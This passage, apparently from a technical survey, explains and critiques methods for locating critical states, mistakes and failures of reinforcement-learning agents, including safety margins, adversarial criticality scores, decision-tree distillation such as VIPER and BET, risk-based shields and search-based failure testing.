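A single random action may be too mild a test, since a good agent often recovers from it. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore replaces n consecutive actions with random ones and measures how far the discounted return falls over a much longer period. It repeats the experiment until the average is precise enough. This is too slow to do while an agent is operating, so the method also uses a substitute measure that is faster to compute from present and past observations, and uses earlier experiments to estimate how this measure relates to the fall in return. The resulting safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before there is at least a 5% chance of losing more than a chosen amount.

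*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of the agent's losses fell within the 5% of decisions with the lowest safety margins. It concludes that supervising those decisions could prevent nearly half of the losses. This is evidence that failures cluster where actions matter, but a low-margin decision may not be the one that caused the loss, and a supervisor would have to know a better action.

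Random actions can also be too crude for a robot. A trained robot arm rarely swings in an arbitrary direction, but it may well close its gripper slightly too far to the left. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looks for states in which an error this small can ruin the task. It studies policies that learn by copying an expert's demonstrations, not by earning rewards, although its method uses tools from reinforcement learning.

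They freeze the policy and train an adversary that can add a small disturbance δ to each action, up to a fixed limit in every direction. The adversary receives −1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it learns to cause failures. Training also produces a value estimate Q̄, which is higher when failure is more likely. The criticality of a demonstrated state is

C(s) = max Q̄(s, expert action + δ) − Q̄(s, expert action),

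where the maximum is over all disturbances within the limit. Suppose the expert's action leads to success 90% of the time, and the worst small disturbance reduces this to 20%. Ignoring discounting, the values are −0.9 and −0.2, and the score is 0.7. In practice the trained adversary supplies the disturbance. Q̄ also assumes that the adversary will keep interfering at later steps, so the score isn't quite the effect of one isolated error.

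In a simulated hammering task, Ciftci and colleagues' score peaked just before the robot grasped the hammer, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. A slight misalignment at that point makes the hammer fall later, even though nothing important visibly happens at the time. Huang and colleagues' score missed this phase and peaked when the robot was in contact with objects. Ciftci and colleagues point out that their score, unlike an average over all actions, needs accurate values only for actions close to those the policy takes. Their method also requires extra interaction with the environment, including deliberate failures. On a real robot arm, the adversary needed 50 attempts at stacking cubes and 150 at hanging a roll of tape on a hook.

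Because the expert's action is known in every demonstrated state, Ciftci and colleagues can also check whether the policy errs in critical states. In simulated cube stacking, the policy's actions tended to be further from the expert's in states with higher scores. In a peg insertion task, the policy was already accurate in critical states, and giving those states more weight in training didn't help. In the CartPole comparison, the weaker policy also did relatively well in the most important states. Together, these results suggest that the overlap between critical and error-prone states varies a lot from task to task.

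### Was the action saving the result or harming it?

If a different action changes the result, the agent's own action may have helped or hurt the result. StateMask's objective uses the absolute change, which doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The table shows four invented decisions, each with three possible actions, and gives the return that follows each action, assuming good play afterwards. The substitute is chosen at random from the two actions the agent didn't take.

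| Decision | Agent's action | Other two actions | Average change after substitution | Absolute change | Size of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 10 | 3 and 1 | −8 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmful | 2 | 11 and 9 | +8 | 8 | 9 |
| Good but not best | 8 | 10 and 0 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The saving and the harmful decision have the same absolute change of 8, although one is the best action available and the other is the worst. After the substitution, the return falls if the agent's action was better than the average alternative and rises if it was worse, so the sign of the change distinguishes the two decisions. McNamee and Chockler's causal effect uses the opposite sign, so it is positive for the saving decision and negative for the harmful one. The Ochiai score for failure makes a similar distinction relative to the default action.

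A rise is strong evidence of a mistake, because if the alternatives do better on average, at least one of them must be better than what the agent did. A fall or no change doesn't rule out a mistake. The third decision in the table beats the average alternative but is still a mistake of size 2. The fourth is a mistake of size 5 but produces no average change, because one alternative is much better and the other is much worse. Catching such mistakes requires trying each alternative separately instead of averaging over them, which is feasible with four joystick directions but much harder with the continuous movements of a robot arm.

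Even when a different action improves the result, the original action at that step may not have been the mistake. The agent itself usually chooses the actions after the substitution, so the new action may help only by keeping the agent away from a place where it would err later, as in Cliff Walking.

StateMask can also miss good and bad decisions that offset each other in the same episode, because it compares total returns and not the effects of single steps. Suppose an episode earns 10 and contains both the saving decision and the harmful decision from the table, and their effects add up. Masking only the saving decision reduces the return to 2, and masking only the harmful one raises it to 18. Either way, the return changes by 8, but masking both leaves the return at 10. Since the sparsity constraint rewards masking, StateMask's best solution is to mask both, and the explanation then presents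 the best and the worst decision of the episode as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave it to future work.

MAGIC-MASK's objective takes the absolute difference within each episode before averaging, so a gain in one episode can't cancel a loss in another. The effects of two steps in the same episode can still cancel, however. Methods that give each step its own signed credit avoid this problem. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists as a desirable property that the credits of all steps add up to the episode's return relative to a baseline. Credits of +8 and −8 cancel in that total, but both are still visible when the steps are examined individually.

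Another option is to drop the absolute value and train the mask to maximise the return. In the example, such a mask would randomise the harmful decision, keep the saving one and earn 18. Cheng and colleagues tried this and report that their original objective gave more faithful explanations of agents that were not well trained. But their measure of faithfulness also uses the absolute change in reward, so it gives full credit for highlighting a harmful decision, which a mask that maximises the return ranks as least important. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which version better separates mistakes from good decisions. They also took the absolute value of the scores from EDGE and the other methods they compared with StateMask, which removed any sign those scores had.

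Other measures lose the sign in different ways. *CARL* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents that search the web for answers. It defines the criticality of a state as the standard deviation of the final reward when only the choice of action in that state varies. If one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, the standard deviation is 0.3 whether the agent picks the right action 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and it is zero if the agent always picks the wrong one.

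Without an expert to supply the right action, the adversarial score can also miss states where the agent usually fails. Ciftci and colleagues measure disturbances around the expert's action, which they assume to be good. If someone measured them around the agent's own action instead, and that action already failed 95% of the time, even the worst disturbance could add only 0.05 to the score, so the state would look forgiving.

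When a game can end only in a win or a loss, a different action in a lost game can't make the result worse, so any change in the result is an improvement. Guo and colleagues rely on this when they search lost games for better actions. Restricting the search to lost games also keeps decisions that saved a game from displacing harmful ones. The cliff-edge problem remains, because the decisive mistake may still have come later.

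## Third view: look where the agent's decisions are inconsistent

A log of an agent's states and actions shows where the agent always takes the same action and where it switches between actions, but not which choices mattered.

BET, the Backbone Extract Tree, uses the consistency of an agent's decisions to estimate where it is likely to err. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that an agent is less prone to error in states where it "consistently executes uniform decisions". Their reasoning is that most decisions are obvious, and errors arise where similar situations call for different actions. BET identifies typical states in which the agent takes a given action, called Bones, and treats a state as riskier the further it lies from them.

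BET uses only states and actions, not rewards, so it can't distinguish state A from state C in the earlier four-state table. If an agent makes the same mistake every time it meets a certain situation, BET puts a Bone in the middle of the states where this happens and treats the area as safe.

BET is also a surrogate model, and it is partly a response to the problems with the usual kind, decision trees.

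### Copying an agent into a decision tree

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. Standard algorithms can grow one from a log by choosing, at each step, the question that best separates the recorded actions. VIPER also queries the agent in the states that the copy reaches, so it isn't limited to a fixed log.

VIPER takes this procedure from an older algorithm, DAGGER, but also uses the agent's action values. Before training each tree, it resamples the data so that each state appears in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s,a), where V(s) is the agent's value for the state. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, this is the best-minus-worst score from HIGHLIGHTS. Training therefore concentrates on states where, by the agent's estimate, a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. If the network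 outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of action values.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In a version of Pong that describes the game with seven numbers instead of an image, Bastani and colleagues' tree needed 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAGGER's needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459. For CartPole, three nodes were enough, one for a question and two for its possible answers. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

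Harder tasks can require very large trees. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree earned 4,014 points, against 4,189 for the network, but it had 9,757 nodes and was probably too large for anyone to read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a strict test of transparency, which is that a person should be able to work through the model's calculations in a reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole tree from the length of the path to one decision, and the two can differ greatly. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with a maximum depth of 15 contain about 1,800 questions each, but any single decision uses at most 15 of them.

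A person can follow those 15 questions to see why the copy chose its action, but learns little from them about the policy as a whole or where it is fragile. Lipton concludes that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of VIPER's trees, which always give rules for an action but are too deep for people to work through themselves.

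Keeping the tree small usually makes it a worse copy of the agent. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a tree with 100 end points that picks the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, although its choice is almost always among the agent's top three. A small tree with obscure questions may also be harder for people to read than a large one with clear questions, as *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) points out. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of readable policy and found that none offered the best balance of interpretability and performance across tasks.

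A computer can check a decision tree even when people can't read it. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. They added a node that chooses a safer action there, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, so the solver had found a mistake in the extracted tree rather than in the agent.

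### Keeping the states near the boundary

Before BET, its lead author, Xiao Liu, worked on a method that keeps almost exactly the opposite states. *Keeping Minimal Experience to Achieve Efficient Interpretable Policy Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) first described it as BCMER. The published version, *Effective Interpretable Policy Distillation via Critical Experience Point Identification* (2023), introduced the name BOCMER, which the BET paper uses.

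A well-trained agent's log is very repetitive. In a game where a predator chases prey across a grid, most records came from moments when the two were already close together. A copy trained on more of these records learns little about where the agent switches from one action to another.

The method therefore sorts the recorded states into boundary points and interior points. For each state, it finds the nearest recorded state in which the agent took a different action. If another state with the original action is closer to that neighbour, the original state is an interior point and the method discards it. Suppose the agent goes left at states −1, 0 and 1 and right at 3, 4 and 5. The nearest "right" state to 0 is 3, and 1 is closer to 3 than 0 is, so the method discards 0. It keeps only 1 and 3. The copy then takes the action of the nearest remaining state, so it switches from left to right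 at 2, as it would with all six records.

Of 10,000 records, this left between 1.4% and 19.1%, depending on the game. The copies lost almost no reward in three of the four games and somewhat more in Flappy Bird.

The formula in the 2022 preprint can discard points that affect a nearest-neighbour copy, although the preprint argues that discarding interior points never does. Suppose the agent goes right at 0 and left at 1 and −2. The formula discards −2 because 1 is closer to 0 than −2 is, and the copy then goes right at −1.5 instead of left. The preprint's illustration shows a stricter test, in which the other state (1) must also be closer to the original state (−2) than the neighbour (0) is. This test would keep −2.

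BOCMER's boundary points are useful for reproducing an agent with little data. They are less useful for describing its behaviour, because they are by design the least typical examples of each action. BET instead keeps the cluster centres and treats the space between them as risky.

### How BET builds its tree

Liu and colleagues build the tree from the top down:

1. Record the agent's play and split the episodes into separate pairs of state and action.
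2. Group the states by the action the agent took.
3. Divide each group into a chosen number of clusters and average the states in each cluster. These averages are the Bones.
4. For every recorded state, calculate the average distance to the Bones of each action, and send the state down the branch for the action with the smallest average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in each branch, using only the states that arrived there. A branch needs no further division once all its states have the same action.

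Suppose the agent goes left at −1, 0, 1 and 10, and right at 3, 4 and 5. With one Bone per action, the Bones are at 2.5 for left and 4 for right, so the dividing line is at 3.25. States −1, 0, 1 and 3 go down the left branch, and 4, 5 and 10 go down the right branch. This misclassifies 3 and 10, so the tree splits each branch again. The new Bones are at 0 for left and 3 for right in the left branch, and at 4.5 for right and 10 for left in the right branch. The tree then reproduces all seven decisions.

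The Bone at 2.5 is a poor example of going left. It lies closest to state 3, where the agent went right, and it is there only because state 10 pulled the average away from the other three states. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, object to averages in general because outliers distort them and they can fall between separate groups of states. An average may also be an impossible situation, such as a blend of two positions in a game. Vamshi and Yang avoid this by replacing each learned reference point with the nearest real example.

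Using two Bones for each action places the left Bones at 0 and 10, which is much more sensible, but it causes a different problem in step 4. If the right Bones are at 3.5 and 5, state 0 has an average distance of 5 to the left Bones and 4.25 to the right ones, so the rule sends it down the right branch even though it coincides with a left Bone. The next level can correct this error because each state keeps its recorded action, but sending each state down the branch of its nearest Bone would have avoided it.

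### Are Bones easier to read?

Liu and colleagues argue that BET stays readable as it grows because every branch stands for an action. Each step down the tree gives a provisional answer, which the next level refines. An ordinary tree instead asks questions such as how high the ball is, which aren't tied to any particular action.

This helps someone who wants to know what a branch means, but the answers can be misleading. In the example with one Bone per action, state 3 first goes down the left branch before it ends up as "right". It is also harder to see why a state takes a certain branch. "Is the ball above the paddle?" involves two features, while distance to a Bone normally involves all of them. That distance also depends on how the features are scaled, and a distance in metres and a speed in kilometres per hour have no natural common scale. The number of Bones can also grow quickly. With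 four actions, two Bones per action and three levels, a tree can have 21 nodes and 168 Bones. By Lipton's test, that may be harder to work through than a decision tree of moderate size.

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, similarly acknowledge that their own method, which also assigns each state to its nearest centre, may produce regions whose boundaries are too complex to offer any insight. The method fits a simple linear rule in each region and adds new centres where the agent's value estimates for the copy's actions are lowest. This needs much more access to the agent than BET does, but it produced compact copies. In LunarLander, the copies used 56 regions on average, compared with 152 when new centres were placed at random, and scored 155 points against the agent's 162.

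The centres in this method mean almost the opposite of Bones. Many of them are near the ground in LunarLander, where the craft has to manoeuvre carefully to avoid a crash. A dense group of centres therefore marks an area where the policy is complicated, and being close to a centre does not indicate safety. The selection rule is also an imperfect way to find bad copying, because a low value can mean that the situation is already bad and no action would help much.

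Some evidence suggests that typical examples help people foresee failures. Vamshi and Yang showed 25 participants a representative image for each action of a driving agent, while another 25 received no explanation. Both groups judged how safely the agent would drive in 20 scenarios. They gave similar ratings for ten ordinary scenarios, in which the agent drove safely. The other ten had unfamiliar roads and obstacles, and the agent failed in them. The group without examples tended to overestimate the agent's safety in these scenarios, while the group that saw examples was more cautious. No explanation is a weak baseline, but the result suggests that people can notice when a situation looks unlike anything the agent handles well.

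Plain cluster centres did poorly in the same work. When Vamshi and Yang used them as the reference points for choosing actions, the resulting policy scored −423 in LunarLander, compared with 215 for the original agent and 218 for their own selection method. This result doesn't apply directly to BET, which nearly matched its agent's score in that game. Among other differences, Vamshi and Yang compared states in the network's internal representation, and their policy had no lower levels to correct early errors. BET's lower levels may account for much of its performance, and the easily displayed Bones at the top may describe the agent only roughly.

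### From distances to probabilities

To express how strongly a state points to each action, BET turns the distance d to each Bone into a similarity with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²). The similarity is 1 at the Bone and falls towards 0 with distance, and the width σ determines how fast. For each action, BET adds up the similarities to that action's Bones and calls the total S. The probability of action i is then

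P(i) = exp(S_i) / Σ exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all actions. Liu and colleagues call this an unnormalised probability and add another equation that divides it by the total over all actions. That total is already 1, so the extra step changes nothing.

In this example, a single node has one Bone for left at 0 and one for right at 4, with σ = 1. The last column shows the result if BET simply divided the similarity to the left Bone by the sum of both similarities.

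| State | Similarity to left Bone | Similarity to right Bone | BET's probability of left | Left's share of total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

BET's predictions are equally uncertain for states 2 and −10, but for different reasons. State 2 lies halfway between the Bones, so the log contains similar states where the agent went left and others where it went right. State −10 is far from everything in the log. It is closer to the left Bone, but its similarities to both Bones are so small that the second exponential turns them into nearly equal probabilities. The simple share in the last column would give left a probability of almost 1 there. The second exponential therefore makes BET's predictions uncertain for unfamiliar states.

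This can be useful, since an agent may well be unreliable in a situation it has hardly ever met. But the remedies differ: at state 2, someone should check whether the agent distinguishes two similar situations correctly, while state −10 calls for more experience or a human in control. The distances to the Bones show which remedy is needed, which the probability alone doesn't. State 2 is 2 away from both Bones, while state −10 is 10 and 14 away. Liu and colleagues tried BET on a two-dimensional data set with three classes of 100 points and found that the error-prone areas lay mainly near the boundaries between classes, which matches state 2. This result is little evidence about state −10, which would correspond to a place far from all the data.

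The kernel width can also reverse the ranking. With σ = 10, the probability of left is 0.52 at state 0 and 0.56 at state −10, so BET would assign higher confidence to the remote state than to the Bone.

The probabilities are also hard to compare between tasks. In the example, the probability can't exceed about 0.73, even for state 0, which is as typical as a state can be. With four actions, one Bone per action and the other Bones far away, a state on a Bone would get only 0.48. The number of actions can also vary between nodes of the same tree, so a lower probability at one node doesn't necessarily mean a greater risk.

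A more serious problem for the hypothesis is that BET doesn't measure consistency directly. It clusters the states for each action separately, and the number of states in a cluster doesn't affect the probability. Suppose the agent goes left 95 times and right 5 times in 100 very similar situations. The left and right Bones end up in almost the same place, so both actions get a probability of about 0.5, just as they would if the agent had split its choices evenly. If a user instead judged risk by distance to the nearest Bone, these situations would look very safe.

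BET can also make the opposite error and treat consistent decisions as risky. If an agent goes left everywhere from −20 to 0 and the only left Bone is at −10, both ends of the range are 10 away from the Bone, so BET treats them as risky. More clusters would help, but someone has to choose how many.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

Liu and colleagues also use the Bones to estimate how much a state would have to change before the agent acted differently. A state near a Bone belongs firmly to that Bone's action, so the change should push it towards a Bone for another action. They describe this idea without giving a formula, but one is easy to derive for the simplest case, with one Bone per action and ordinary straight-line distance:

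smallest change = (d₂² − d₁²) / 2D.

Here d₁ is the distance from the state to the Bone of the current action, d₂ is its distance to the Bone of the other action, and D is the distance between the two Bones. In the example, state 1 is 1 away from the left Bone and 3 away from the right one, so the smallest change is (9 − 1)/8 = 1, which moves it to the dividing line at state 2. State 0 needs a change of 2.

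BET gives state −10 the lowest possible confidence, but altering its decision takes a change of 12, by far the largest of these. A user looking for unstable decisions would therefore miss a state that a user looking for uncertain ones would find at once. When the tree has several levels, crossing a dividing line near the top may lead to the same action by another route, so the calculation has to consider every branch that leads to a different final action.

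Ordinary decision trees allow the same kind of calculation. For a given state, Bastani and colleagues compute the smallest change needed to reach each leaf that gives a different action, then take the smallest of these changes. For the 769-node Pong tree, this took less than 2.9 seconds at each of five states. They also checked a neural network at the same states with Reluplex, a verification program. Four checks took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

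In both cases, the result is exact only for the copy. The agent itself may change its decision sooner, later or not at all, and the only way to find out is to query it. Liu and colleagues also describe the changed decision as wrong, but a different action may be right in a different state.

### Does the training converge?

BET's training tries to keep the states in each cluster close to their Bone. The cost that Liu and colleagues want to minimise is

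J = Σ P(node) Σ log CSS,

where P(node) is the probability of reaching a node and CSS is the total distance between the states in a cluster and their Bone. They argue that each update reduces J and that J can't fall below zero, so the training must converge.

The first half of the argument confuses a difference with a ratio. Liu and colleagues begin with the difference between the new and old costs, replace it with the ratio of new to old, and conclude from the positive ratio that the cost has not increased. But the ratio can also be positive when the cost increases. If the cost rises from 10 to 12, for example, the difference is 2 and the ratio is 1.2.

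The lower limit of zero is also wrong. A total distance can't be negative, but its logarithm is negative whenever the distance is less than 1. The logarithm has no lower limit, because the distance falls to zero when every state in a cluster coincides with its Bone.

The definition of distance also matters, because the average of a group minimises the sum of squared distances to its members but not necessarily the sum of ordinary distances. For states 0, 1 and 5, the average is 2, and the ordinary distances to it add up to 6. A Bone at 1 would reduce the total to 5. If BET uses ordinary distances, moving a Bone to the average of its cluster can therefore increase the total distance.

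Most of this can be fixed. If the distances are squared and the logarithm is dropped, the standard argument that k-means clustering eventually stops applies to each group of states. Assigning every state to its nearest centre can't increase the total, and neither can moving each centre to the average of its states. Since there are only finitely many ways to divide up the states, the process must eventually stop. If BET finishes the clustering at one level before it starts on the next, and the tree has a maximum depth, the whole procedure stops too.

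The clustering can stop without finding the best Bones, because a falling cost with a lower limit can settle well above its minimum. Liu and colleagues conclude from the falling, bounded cost that the optimisation is convex, which would make any local minimum the best possible solution, but that doesn't follow. Suppose an agent takes the same action in four states, at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high: (0,0), (0,1), (4,0) and (4,1). The best two Bones are at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), with a total squared distance of 1. If the clustering starts with centres at (2,0) and (2,1), the total is 16. Every state is already assigned to its nearest centre, and each centre is the average of its states, so the centres don't move.

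In this second solution, both Bones lie in the middle of the rectangle, where the agent has never been, and all four states it visited are 2 away from the nearest Bone. The Bones, and the states that BET labels error-prone, can therefore depend on where the clustering starts. The cost measures how compact the clusters are, not how often BET and the agent choose the same action, so a low cost doesn't mean that the copy is good. Liu and colleagues define a separate loss for that, but the printed formula adds up the agreements. Minimising it would produce a copy that disagrees with the agent as often as possible, so they presumably meant to count the disagreements.

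## Fourth view: measure risk against a safety requirement

BET and summaries built on the agent's own values can both miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. A crash is visible even if the agent acted consistently and confidently. The fourth approach therefore searches for situations in which the agent is likely to break a stated requirement, such as "never collide".

Checking a safety requirement can also reveal faults that don't lower the reward. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) separates functional faults, in which the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it earns less than it should. A driverless car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner and earn more, so it would have a functional fault but no reward fault. Ignoring the sign could even be the best action if judged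 only by return. Conversely, a car that never leaves the garage avoids collisions but has a reward fault.

### Calculating the risk of each action

The risk can be calculated exactly if someone has a model that gives the probability of every next state after every action. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state as the lowest probability of breaking the requirement within h steps that any policy can achieve from there. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

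risk(s,a,h) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × risk(s′,h − 1).

The user then chooses a threshold ε, and an action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than ε. This sorts the states into four classes:

- In a safe state, every action is safe.
- In a critical state, some actions are safe and others are not.
- In a dangerous state, no action is safe, but the agent has not yet broken the requirement.
- In an unsafe state, it has.

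Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry and can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. The road is dry with probability 0.9 and icy with probability 0.1.

| Action | Risk afterwards if dry | Risk afterwards if icy | Risk of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Keep speed | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Accelerate | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 0.05, only braking is safe, so the state is critical. At 0.2, keeping the same speed is also safe, but the state is still critical. At 0.7 the state is safe, and at 0.02 it is dangerous.

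A shield is a program that blocks actions whose risk is too high and lets the agent choose among the rest. It would force this car to brake at a threshold of 0.05. It would also do so at 0.02, because Rieder and colleagues' shield permits only the lowest-risk action in a dangerous state.

A state can be "critical" in this sense even when the choice of action matters little. With a threshold of 0.075, a state whose two actions have risks of 0.07 and 0.08 is critical, while a state with risks of 0.08 and 0.90 is only "dangerous", although the choice matters far more there.

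The counterpart to the size of a mistake is the risk of the chosen action minus the lowest risk of any available action. Keeping the same speed adds 0.07 to the risk, and accelerating adds 0.61. The formula assumes the safest possible behaviour after the chosen action. This avoids the problem in Cliff Walking, where the agent's later errors counted against earlier decisions.

The same assumption can make the agent look safer than it is. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing an immediate crash and otherwise leads back to a state from which a careful agent would never crash. Its risk is 0.05, so a shield with a threshold of 0.075 permits it every time. An agent that takes it 14 times has about an even chance of crashing.

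### Explaining what the shield blocks

Shields are usually large lookup tables, which are about as hard to understand as the agent's network. Rieder and colleagues replace the table with three levels of small trees. In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed:

1. The first tree sorts states into the four classes. It classifies this one as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
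2. The second tree covers only the states in that branch and gives the permitted actions. Within 5 metres, the car may only brake.
3. The third tree shows what could happen after the blocked action. The car would move to position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

When outcomes depend on chance, the third tree collects the most probable paths to a violation until their total probability exceeds the threshold. In Frozen Lake, a game where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes, Rieder and colleagues set the threshold at 0.075. For one blocked move north, the tree shows paths into a hole with a total probability of 0.08.

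The trees are much smaller than the tables. For a three-lane motorway on which the car can change speed, the lookup table has 232,216 entries and a single tree for the whole shield has 555 nodes. In the hierarchy, the first-level tree has 57 nodes and the second-level trees have 45 on average. On a simpler three-lane road with fixed speeds, the single tree has 18 nodes and the first-level tree has 17, so the hierarchy hardly helps. The trees are small partly because they use questions supplied by people, such as how far away the nearest hole is. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

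These trees explain the environment's dangers and the shield's response, not the agent. The risk calculation doesn't use the agent's policy, so a perfect driver and a reckless one would get the same four classes. Finding the reckless driver's errors requires comparing its choices with the calculated risks, for instance by recording every action the shield blocks. If the model is accurate, this comes closer than any of the other methods to a direct list of wrong decisions.

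### Learning from agents that fail more often

Without a full model, researchers have to find failures by running the agent, and a good agent rarely fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car that must crash less than once in 100 million miles. Showing this by ordinary testing would take at least 100 million miles of driving.

They solve this by learning from weaker versions of the same agent. During training, they record each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. They then train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they draw many starting conditions at random, run the final agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeat until the agent fails.

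They tested this on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The table gives the median across five agents.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find one failure. The predictor needed 70 minutes of training and then 6 minutes of search.

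The predictor also helps estimate how often the agent fails. Testing mostly hard cases would exaggerate the failure rate, so Uesato and colleagues weight each failure by the normal frequency of its starting condition divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose 1% of tracks are hard, but 50 of the 100 tests use hard tracks, and the car crashes in ten of those and in none of the others. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.02/100, or 0.2%. For the humanoid, estimating the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes this way and 510,000 with random testing.

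All this assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways, though not necessarily equally often. If an early agent crashes 100 times as often as the final one on every track, the ranking of tracks by crash rate is the same for both. But if training fixes the old failures and introduces new ones, a search guided by the predictor may miss the new ones.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *DreamTest*. They ran the final version of a parking agent from 4,547 starting conditions in its training log. It succeeded in 71 cases logged as failures, so well over half of the logged failures were out of date. It also failed in 20 cases logged as successes. Overall, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Earlier evaluations had treated such logs as ground truth.

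Later methods also make more use of the training log. INDAGO, by Biagiola and Tonella, predicts failures from logged starting conditions, then searches for conditions with a high predicted probability of failure, for example by improving a candidate step by step. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds a second goal of finding conditions that differ from each other, because many versions of the same crash reveal little more than one.

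DreamTest learns from every step of the logged episodes, not only their starts and results. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the agent's next action and what happens afterwards, and uses it to generate whole episodes from a new starting condition. At each generated step, the model estimates the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that ending there would be a failure. DreamTest multiplies the two, adds up the products over the episode and averages the totals over several generated episodes.

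With the same number of real simulations, DreamTest found 29% more new failures than the best earlier combination of predictor and search in parking, 22% more with a humanoid, and 79% more with a small self-driving car. The imagined episodes help choose what to test, but a crash in one isn't evidence against the agent until it also happens in the simulator.

### Putting the agent in difficult positions

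Training logs contain only situations that came up in training. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate new situations. They train a network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress a frame into 100 numbers and reconstruct it. Training gives extra weight to parts of the picture that influence the agent, because an ordinary reconstruction may omit something as small as the ball in Pong. They then adjust the 100 numbers until the generated frame has a chosen property, such as the agent assigning a low value to even its best action.

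In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames in which the agent gave that action a high value. Every action's set included frames with little oxygen, where going up was the only sensible choice. When they watched the agent play, they found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

In a driving simulator, they trained an agent among careful pedestrians and generated images of states that the agent rated as bad. The images included other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They then tested the agent among pedestrians who crossed the road while looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

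The second discovery depended on a person noticing that something was missing from the pictures. Huang and colleagues' Pong study suggests that people are not very good at this. The search relied on the agent's own values, and confirming the fault required a simulator test against the requirement not to hit pedestrians.

Generated frames may also be misleading. A Pong agent still scored 14 points when it played from reconstructed frames instead of real ones, but a Q*bert agent's score fell from 64 to 31. Odd behaviour in a generated state may therefore be caused by a poorly generated frame.

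Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, use only positions that the game can actually reach:

1. A search program plays the game without the agent. It tries one action after another and backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it finds a way to complete the task.
2. It marks the boundary states on this path. These are states from which success is still possible, but where a wrong action can make failure certain.
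3. The tester replays the path up to a boundary state, or a few steps before or after it, and lets the agent take over for a fixed number of steps.
4. The tester repeats this several times and records how often the agent fails.

If actions have random effects, the search has to repeat each action often enough for all its possible outcomes to appear. It takes 22 attempts for an outcome with a probability of 0.1 to have a 90% chance of appearing at least once.

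Tappler and colleagues tested agents on Super Mario Bros., with ten repetitions and 40 steps per test. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed in about 10% of tests at boundary states, while the agent with the most available actions failed in about 38%. Starting slightly before or after the boundary exposed further failures. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took days on a computing cluster.

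They deliberately leave out positions in which the agent can't avoid failure. The search has shown that each remaining position has a way out, so in a game without chance, an agent that dies must have made at least one mistake after taking over. However, the 38% isn't a failure rate for normal play, because the agent might never reach some of these positions by itself.

### Building faulty episodes from old ones

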